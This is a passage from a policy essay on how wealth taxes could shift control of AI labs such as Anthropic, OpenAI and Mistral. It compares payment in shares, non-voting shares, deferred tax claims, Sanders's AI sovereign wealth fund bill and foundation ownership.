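The episode has made people doubt other independent boards. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, before Anthropic published the trust's terms, that shareholders might be able to override any trustee decision they disliked. One commenter replied that OpenAI's board had real power and lost a contest it might have won. Prediction markets had put the chance of Altman's return below half for long stretches of the episode. Another commenter answered that the traders might not have known how weak the board's position was.

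The dispute wasn't mainly about safety, but it shows that employees who own shares can defeat a board that doesn't need their votes.

### The resignations of 2026

Employees can also press for more caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

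Anthropic did not stop. In the month that Coxon left, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development of the most capable models, but it isn't clear that the resignation prompted him. Former employees told Nolan that the company, which its founders still ran, had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

Resignations like these count against the idea that the founders are reliably careful, because the critics had seen them at work. They don't show that other owners would be better, and Coxon and Adler were not asking for shareholders to take over. Anthropic was started by people who left OpenAI because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and their departure created a second company racing to build the same technology.

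### Pressure from lenders, customers and staff

These cases do not strongly favour either side. In one, founders resisted a government. In three others, founders or the companies they led loosened commitments. There are too few cases to settle the question by counting them, and they differ in almost everything besides ownership.

Founders also choose their companies' legal structures. Anthropic's founders created a trust that can elect most of the board, and Musk removed the one legal commitment xAI had. If Anthropic proves more careful than xAI, the reason could be the trust or the kind of people who would set one up.

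No leading AI lab has ever answered mainly to ordinary outside shareholders, so the comparison that would settle the question isn't available. Microsoft comes closest. In late 2022, as it later confirmed, it began testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had reviewed the tests. This fits the fear that outside investors would rush AI development. But investors who care about profit can also slow a company down. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter urged Zuckerberg to cut Meta's capital spending, much of which was going to AI, by at least $5 billion a year. Outside shareholders with a majority of the votes might have insisted on the cut.

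Lenders and customers apply much of the same pressure whoever votes. Google has no vote in Anthropic's general elections, but it can still make a delay expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic also covers chip rent with notes to Broadcom, which compound at 9% interest. On the full $42 billion, that is about $3.8 billion in the first year, so a three-month delay to a model would add more than $900 million of interest before counting any lost sales. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, EconoTimes reports.

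Sharma, who advises on AI standards, suggests that boards plan for this by asking the finance chief, before they approve a launch, to work out how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, customers and executive pay. A lab that can't afford a delay will probably launch on schedule, whether founders or pension funds elect its directors.

### Labs where a trust or a foundation chooses the board

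If the founders of Alphabet or Meta lost enough votes, outside shareholders could choose the directors. Judging by Microsoft and Amazon, these shareholders would usually follow the board's advice on AI and oppose the board mainly over pay, performance and voting rights. The new directors might be more or less cautious than Zuckerberg, but investors would not have chosen them for their views on catastrophic risk.

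At Anthropic, a buyer of the founders' ordinary shares would have no say over the four directors whom the trust elects. According to NPR, abolishing the trust would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders who can vote, so a single founder could block it and outside shareholders could not do it alone. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned NPR that the founders and employees could still ally against the trustees.

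Outside shareholders would have trouble defending the trust, too. Sharma reports that an investor or group can sue to enforce the trust's terms only after holding at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake until the case ends. At November 2026 prices, the stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The company, the trustees and the founders can sue without meeting that threshold.

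Employees have a financial reason to oppose delay. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity when it listed, or about $44 million each on average. Tallarita expects a safety decision that hurts profits to lower the share price, which investors and employees would both notice. They would notice whether or not the founders had sold a few percent of their shares to pay a tax. An annual tax as broad as Senator Warren's could weaken this pressure slightly, because many employees would also be above her 2021 threshold of $50 million. Those who sold shares to pay the tax would lose less if the price fell.

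OpenAI's foundation appoints every director of the business, so new shareholders would have even less formal influence there. Stokel-Walker reports that under the company's safety rules, Altman or somebody he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told him that with so many directors sitting on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce that risk. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. Shareholders don't choose either man, so both would keep their seats even if every founder and early employee sold shares to pay a wealth tax.

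## Ways to collect the tax without moving control

A founder who sells ordinary shares to pay a wealth tax gives up votes along with some of the company's value. Legislators could separate the two by accepting shares instead of cash and deciding whether those shares keep their votes, or by taking a claim on the company's future value and collecting the money later. A founder could also place the votes in a foundation or trust, which a tax on individuals doesn't reach.

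### Paying in shares

Payment in kind means paying a tax in shares instead of cash. Gabriel Zucman suggested it in an interview with Le Monde's Cosnard and Riché (2025), who had asked how the owners of an unprofitable company such as Mistral could pay his 2% tax. He said the state could keep the shares or resell them, for example to the company's employees, with a ban on resale to people living outside France. In a fuller version of the plan, the state would offer the shares first to employees, then to other French investors.

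The ban addresses Philippe Aghion's fear of foreign buyers. To be effective, it would have to bind later owners of the shares too, because otherwise a French buyer could resell them abroad the next day. This restriction would lower the shares' price, and the state would bear the loss.

Payment in kind also removes the need to value a private company. *Solving the Valuation Challenge* (Galle, Gamage and Shanske, 2023) describes an earlier American version that Zucman and Emmanuel Saez proposed. A founder with 100 shares who faces a 1% tax gives the government one share, whatever it is worth. The government then auctions the share, which establishes a market price. *La taxe Zucman* (2026), by the French business think tank Institut de l'entreprise, objects that a tax on innovative companies falls on their valuation rather than their cash. But a founder who can pay in shares needs no cash, and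 doesn't suffer if the valuation later turns out to have been too high.

The founder still loses as many votes as in a sale. At Mistral's 2025 valuation, employees would have to spend about €56 million a year to buy all the shares the three founders handed over. Employees are less threatening owners than a rival company, but they too would have a financial reason to oppose a costly delay.

If employees don't buy the shares, the state becomes a part-owner. Nicolas Dufourcq, who runs Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, complained that he would have to manage the shares and would soon have 2% of the luxury group LVMH, according to 21News' *« Absurde », « communiste », « haine du riche »*. LVMH is a poor example because its controlling shareholder, Bernard Arnault, could pay in cash. Zucman told Le Monde that Arnault received €3 billion in dividends from the company in 2024. Zucman meant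 payment in kind for the rare founders who can't pay in cash.

Galle and colleagues have more serious doubts about the state as a shareholder. Somebody has to decide when the government sells its shares, and regulators might treat a company more leniently if the government stood to profit from them. An independent agency could manage the sales, but the public might not believe it was independent. Many American state constitutions also forbid the state to own shares in private companies. California's constitution bars the legislature from authorising the state to become a stockholder, which would have been an obstacle to Ro Khanna's suggestion that founders hand over shares in exchange for a loan.

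Collecting the tax in non-voting shares would remove part of the problem. The state would receive dividends and the proceeds of any sale but could not choose directors, and the founder would keep every vote. The company would first have to create such shares, as Meta plans to do. Alternatively, a tax law could suspend the votes on any share while the state owned it, which would slightly increase other shareholders' voting power, including the founder's.

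It is harder to settle whether the shares should regain their votes when the state sells them. If they do, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do when a business partner sells them, control is still transferred, only later. If they never regain them, investors may pay less for the shares. Either way, the government has a financial interest in the company's share price while it decides how strictly to regulate the company.

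### Sanders's tax on the companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a payment in kind designed to move control. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is separate from the annual wealth tax that he and Khanna have proposed. It would tax AI companies instead of their founders and require the companies to pay in newly issued stock until the Treasury owned half of each one.

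In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his Senate office, Sanders said of AI that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". A public commission would use the votes to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000.

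The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days. Issuing the new stock would halve existing shareholders' stakes. A founder's 10% stake in a lab would fall to 5%, the same loss as about 14 years of selling shares to pay a 5% annual wealth tax.

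Special voting shares would not protect founders' control, because the bill requires companies to hand over stock in proportion to each class they have issued, regardless of their charters. At Anthropic, that would presumably mean a second Class F share for the Treasury. If the two shares split the class's votes evenly, the co-founders' company's share of the general vote would fall from 50.1% to about 25%. The Treasury would also receive a counterpart to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's share, and the bill doesn't specify how two holders would elect directors whom the trust now elects alone.

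With half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but would need an ally to pass one. The company would owe the fund matching shares whenever it issued more stock, including stock for employees, so new shares would not dilute the public's half. If the company bought back stock from other shareholders, the fund's share would rise above half.

Seven commissioners would cast these votes. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners could not own stock in the companies, and the commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly. These rules would make it hard for a president to take over the commission quickly. But a president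 whose party controlled Congress could appoint four sympathetic members, and the government would then have considerable influence over every leading American lab at once, which is the kind of concentration that worries Tom Davidson and his co-authors.

The bill would also weaken a mission-driven lab's legal commitment to its mission. The commission's directors would have to pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the duties of a public benefit corporation, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The bill doesn't rank the goals, so a director who thought a delay would eliminate too many jobs could put those jobs ahead of safety.

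Sanders's wish to slow AI down conflicts with two other provisions. The commission may not vote its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. It could press one lab to delay a model, but asking every lab to delay together might break the rule. The payout also creates a reason to want higher profits. A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion a year, and under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell stock. Unless the commission chose to sell, the money would have to come largely from dividends, which AI companies seldom pay.

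Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", he writes, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. It also reports that President Trump has discussed government stakes in AI companies with the industry, so the idea has some support on the right.

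### Claims on value without votes

Galle and colleagues, who later helped draft Proposition 40, designed a way for the government to share in a company's value without owning any of it. They call it an unliquidated tax reserve account, or ULTRA, and Proposition 40's deferral account was a version of it. The government records a claim to a percentage of the founder's shares and collects when the founder sells them. The government can't vote or use the legal protections that minority shareholders have against a controlling owner.

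In one example, a shareholder with $90 million of private stock faces a 1% tax. The government takes a 1% claim on the stock, so nobody has to value it in the year of the tax. If she later sells the stock for $100 million, she pays $1 million, and if she sells for $80 million, she pays $800,000.

An annual tax adds to the claim every year, but only on the part that still belongs to the shareholder. At 1% a year, the claim is 1% after one year, 1.99% after two and about 3.94% after four. At a tax rate of *t*, the government's claim after *n* years is

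1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ.

A 2% tax gives the government a claim to about 18% of a founder's holding after ten years. With a 5% tax, the claim is about 40%, and it passes half in the 14th year.

An ULTRA works better than letting founders owe the tax and charging them interest. Under a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that Galle and colleagues discuss, the government would charge about 2.9% a year on postponed tax. Suppose a founder postpones $100 million of tax for ten years and the company's shares grow by 10% a year. The tax owed grows to $133 million, while the shares the founder would have sold to pay it grow to $259 million, so the founder gains $126 million by waiting. With an ULTRA, the government would collect the whole $259 million, so the founder would have no reason to delay a sale for the sake of cheap credit.

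Founders who lived on loans could otherwise postpone the tax for decades, so Galle and colleagues would treat personal borrowing as a partial sale. If the government held a 10% claim, a founder who borrowed $50 million would pay $5 million immediately and get it back after repaying the loan. A founder who spent company money on private jet travel or a run for office would also trigger the tax. Heirs could leave the claim in place or pay it off at a value set by the tax authority's appraisers.

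The government might still wait a very long time for its money, because a founder who wanted to keep control might never sell. A state that needed the tax for hospitals this year could not fund them with an uncollected claim. Founders could also use the wait to lobby for repeal, as wealthy heirs did with the estate tax. To limit both problems, Galle and colleagues would make most very rich taxpayers pay estimated tax in advance, but they might exempt founders with most of their wealth in an early-stage startup. The exemption could cover a founder of Safe Superintelligence, but Anthropic's founders would have a weak case for it because they own tens of billions of dollars of listed stock.

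Another difficulty, raised by Delmotte (2024), is that the tax authority must still roughly value people's assets to identify who is rich enough to owe the tax. This is a minor problem for AI founders, because funding rounds put most of them far above any proposed threshold.

The government would also gain a financial interest in each company's success, much as it would by owning non-voting shares, but it already has one through corporate tax. By McLean's figures, a one-time 5% claim on Larry Page's and Sergey Brin's shares would add only about 3% to what governments already stand to collect from Alphabet, which is unlikely to change how anyone regulates Google.

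Collecting the tax at sale may also help with constitutional objections. According to BSI Economics, some French lawyers argue that the state may tax a gain only when the owner sells the asset. In the United States, *How to Tax the Ultrarich* (Galle, 2026) proposes a tax on the growth of large fortunes, collected at sale with a charge for the delay. A founder would never have to sell shares to pay it. Galle finds annual wealth taxes economically attractive but thinks a tax at sale avoids constitutional risks that followed a 2024 Supreme Court case, *Moore v. United States*.

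### One tax bill paid in three ways

Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and a founder owns 10% of it, with one vote per share and no other wealth. A 5% wealth tax would be $500 million, or 0.5% of the company. The founder could pay in ordinary shares, in non-voting shares, or by giving the government a claim it can collect on later.

In the example of the second method, the lab has first given every shareholder one non-voting share for each ordinary share, and both kinds sell for the same price. The example leaves out capital gains tax, although American law generally treats handing over shares to settle a debt as a sale.

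| How the founder pays | Votes after one payment | Value after one payment | Votes after ten annual payments | Value after ten annual payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Non-voting shares | 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 6.0% |
| Deferral | 10% | 9.5% | 10% | 6.0% |

The founder gives up the same fraction of the company's value in every case. After one payment, the founder's stake is worth $9.5 billion. The government has shares or a claim worth $500 million, and it gains votes only if the founder pays in ordinary shares.

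A founder with 10% of the votes didn't control the lab even before the tax. If each of the founder's shares carried ten votes, the founder would start with 52.6% of the votes. Paying the tax in those shares would end the majority at the second annual payment, because each share would drop to one vote when the state received it. If the founder instead paid in non-voting shares or deferred the tax, the founder would still have 52.6% after ten years. The supply of non-voting shares would run short at the 14th payment, but deferral could continue for as long as the founder held the shares.

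### Foundations and trusts as owners

Founders can also protect control from a wealth tax by giving it to a foundation or trust. Several large companies have operated for years under a foundation or trust whose share of the votes is larger than its share of the equity.

| Company | Who owns the value | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch, a German engineering group | A charitable foundation owns about 94% | A separate trust holds about 93%, with almost no economic stake |
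| Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker | A foundation's holding company owns about 28%, other investors the rest | The same holding company has about 77% |
| Patagonia, an American clothing company | An environmental nonprofit owns 98% | A trust guided by the founding family holds 100% |

Bosch's foundation spends its dividends on charity and has no say in running the company. A separate trust holds the votes, and its members are largely current and former Bosch executives and outside business leaders. Yvon Chouinard's family gave away all of Patagonia in 2022, when it was worth about $3 billion, and paid roughly $17.5 million in gift tax on the 2% of the stock that carried the votes.

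In each case, a wealth tax on individuals would collect little or nothing, because the founding family no longer owns most of the value. The founders gave up far more than the tax would have taken. A founder who wants to stay rich can transfer only the votes and keep the economic rights, paying tax on them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation already have the right to choose most or all of their companies' directors.

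These companies also provide evidence about what happens when the people in control have little of their own money at stake. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than comparable companies, while their financial performance is about the same. This is reassuring, but founders who set up foundations may already have had unusually stable businesses. The studies measured profits and survival, and none of the companies made a product that could cause a global catastrophe.

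Henry Hansmann of Yale and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable when the foundation kept some distance from the company's management, for example by having fewer people on both boards. They didn't study safety, but their finding is a reason for concern about OpenAI, where most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

A foundation with enough votes can act forcefully. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, its foundation demanded sweeping changes to the board. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. Other investors owned most of the stock but could not have stopped this. The foundation intervened because the business was struggling, so an owner of this kind can be patient about research and still press for better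 sales.

American founders can't simply copy Bosch or Novo Nordisk, because a 1969 law limits how much of a business a private foundation may own. The foundation, its major donors and their families may together hold no more than 20% of a company's votes, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. If the donors already have more than 20%, the foundation generally can't keep a significant block of non-voting shares either. The foundation has five years to sell any excess shares it receives as a gift. After that, it owes a tax of 10% of the excess shares' value, which rises to 200% if it still doesn't sell.

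The Ford family's case shows why Congress wanted a limit. In 1936 the family split the Ford Motor Company's stock into voting shares (5% of the total) and non-voting shares. Edsel Ford and his father Henry died in the 1940s and left their non-voting shares to the Ford Foundation, free of estate tax, which had a top rate of about 70% or more. The foundation then owned almost 90% of the company but had no votes, and the family kept control. When the foundation began selling shares to the public in 1956, the shares it sold gained votes, and the family took a special class of stock with 40% of the vote.

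The foundation spent its money on real charitable work, so the arrangement was more than a way to avoid tax. But the public lost the estate tax on most of one of the country's largest fortunes, and the heirs kept control of the company. A wealth tax with an unlimited exemption for foundations would encourage founders to do the same.

Congress created an exception in 2018 to accommodate Newman's Own, a food company that gives its profits to charity. A foundation may now own a whole company if it didn't buy the company and if the profits, minus reasonable reserves for the business, go to charity. No major donor or member of a donor's family may work for the company or sit on its board. The exception therefore suits a founder who has retired or died, but not one who wants to keep running an AI lab.

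Patagonia used a different kind of nonprofit, which may lobby and support political candidates and is exempt from the 20% limit. The family couldn't deduct the gift from its income tax. An AI founder could do the same or, more cheaply, give a trust a share that carries votes but no value. The tax authority would then need to check who really controls the trust. If the founder chooses the trustees and can replace them, the founder still controls the votes.

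### Control with a shrinking stake

The designs that work best for founders have a drawback for everyone else. After ten years of deferred tax, the founder in the example with ten-vote shares would have 52.6% of the votes but only 6% of the value. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, the founder would then come out ahead from a decision that brought them a private benefit of $100 million even if it lost the company up to about $1.67 billion, compared with $1 billion at the start.

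The government would bear much of the loss from a founder's bad decisions. If the founder released an unsafe model for prestige and the company lost $10 billion in value, the founder would lose about $600 million and the government's claim would fall by about $400 million. Under an ULTRA, the government could neither vote against the release nor sue as a minority shareholder. The tax rules would apply if a founder spent company money on private flights, but not if the founder chose a bad strategy.

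If the founder delayed a dangerous model and the company lost $10 billion as a result, the state would also bear $400 million of the cost. People who trust founders with safety should welcome this, since the public would in effect help pay for the delay.

Critics of founder control also object that a founder who pays in non-voting shares or defers the tax becomes less rich but stays just as hard to remove. Legislators who want to reduce founders' control should accept only voting shares and then sell them to many small buyers, while those who want to protect it should prefer deferral.

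Legislators could, however, offer deferral only to founders of labs where an independent body can dismiss the chief executive and halt a release. A founder short of cash would then have to choose between selling shares every year and accepting a check on their power. Deferral would still keep rivals and quick-profit investors from buying control, as the objectors want, while the condition would give critics the assurance that somebody could remove the founder.

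The condition would be hard to write. If founders could appoint their friends to the body, the condition would be a formality. If the government had to approve the members, it would gain influence over the lab without buying a share. A workable rule might set standards for independence, such as no financial stake, no family ties and fixed terms, and let a court decide whether a lab met them. Those standards might still not be enough, since OpenAI's board met most of them in 2023 and could not make its dismissal of Altman last.
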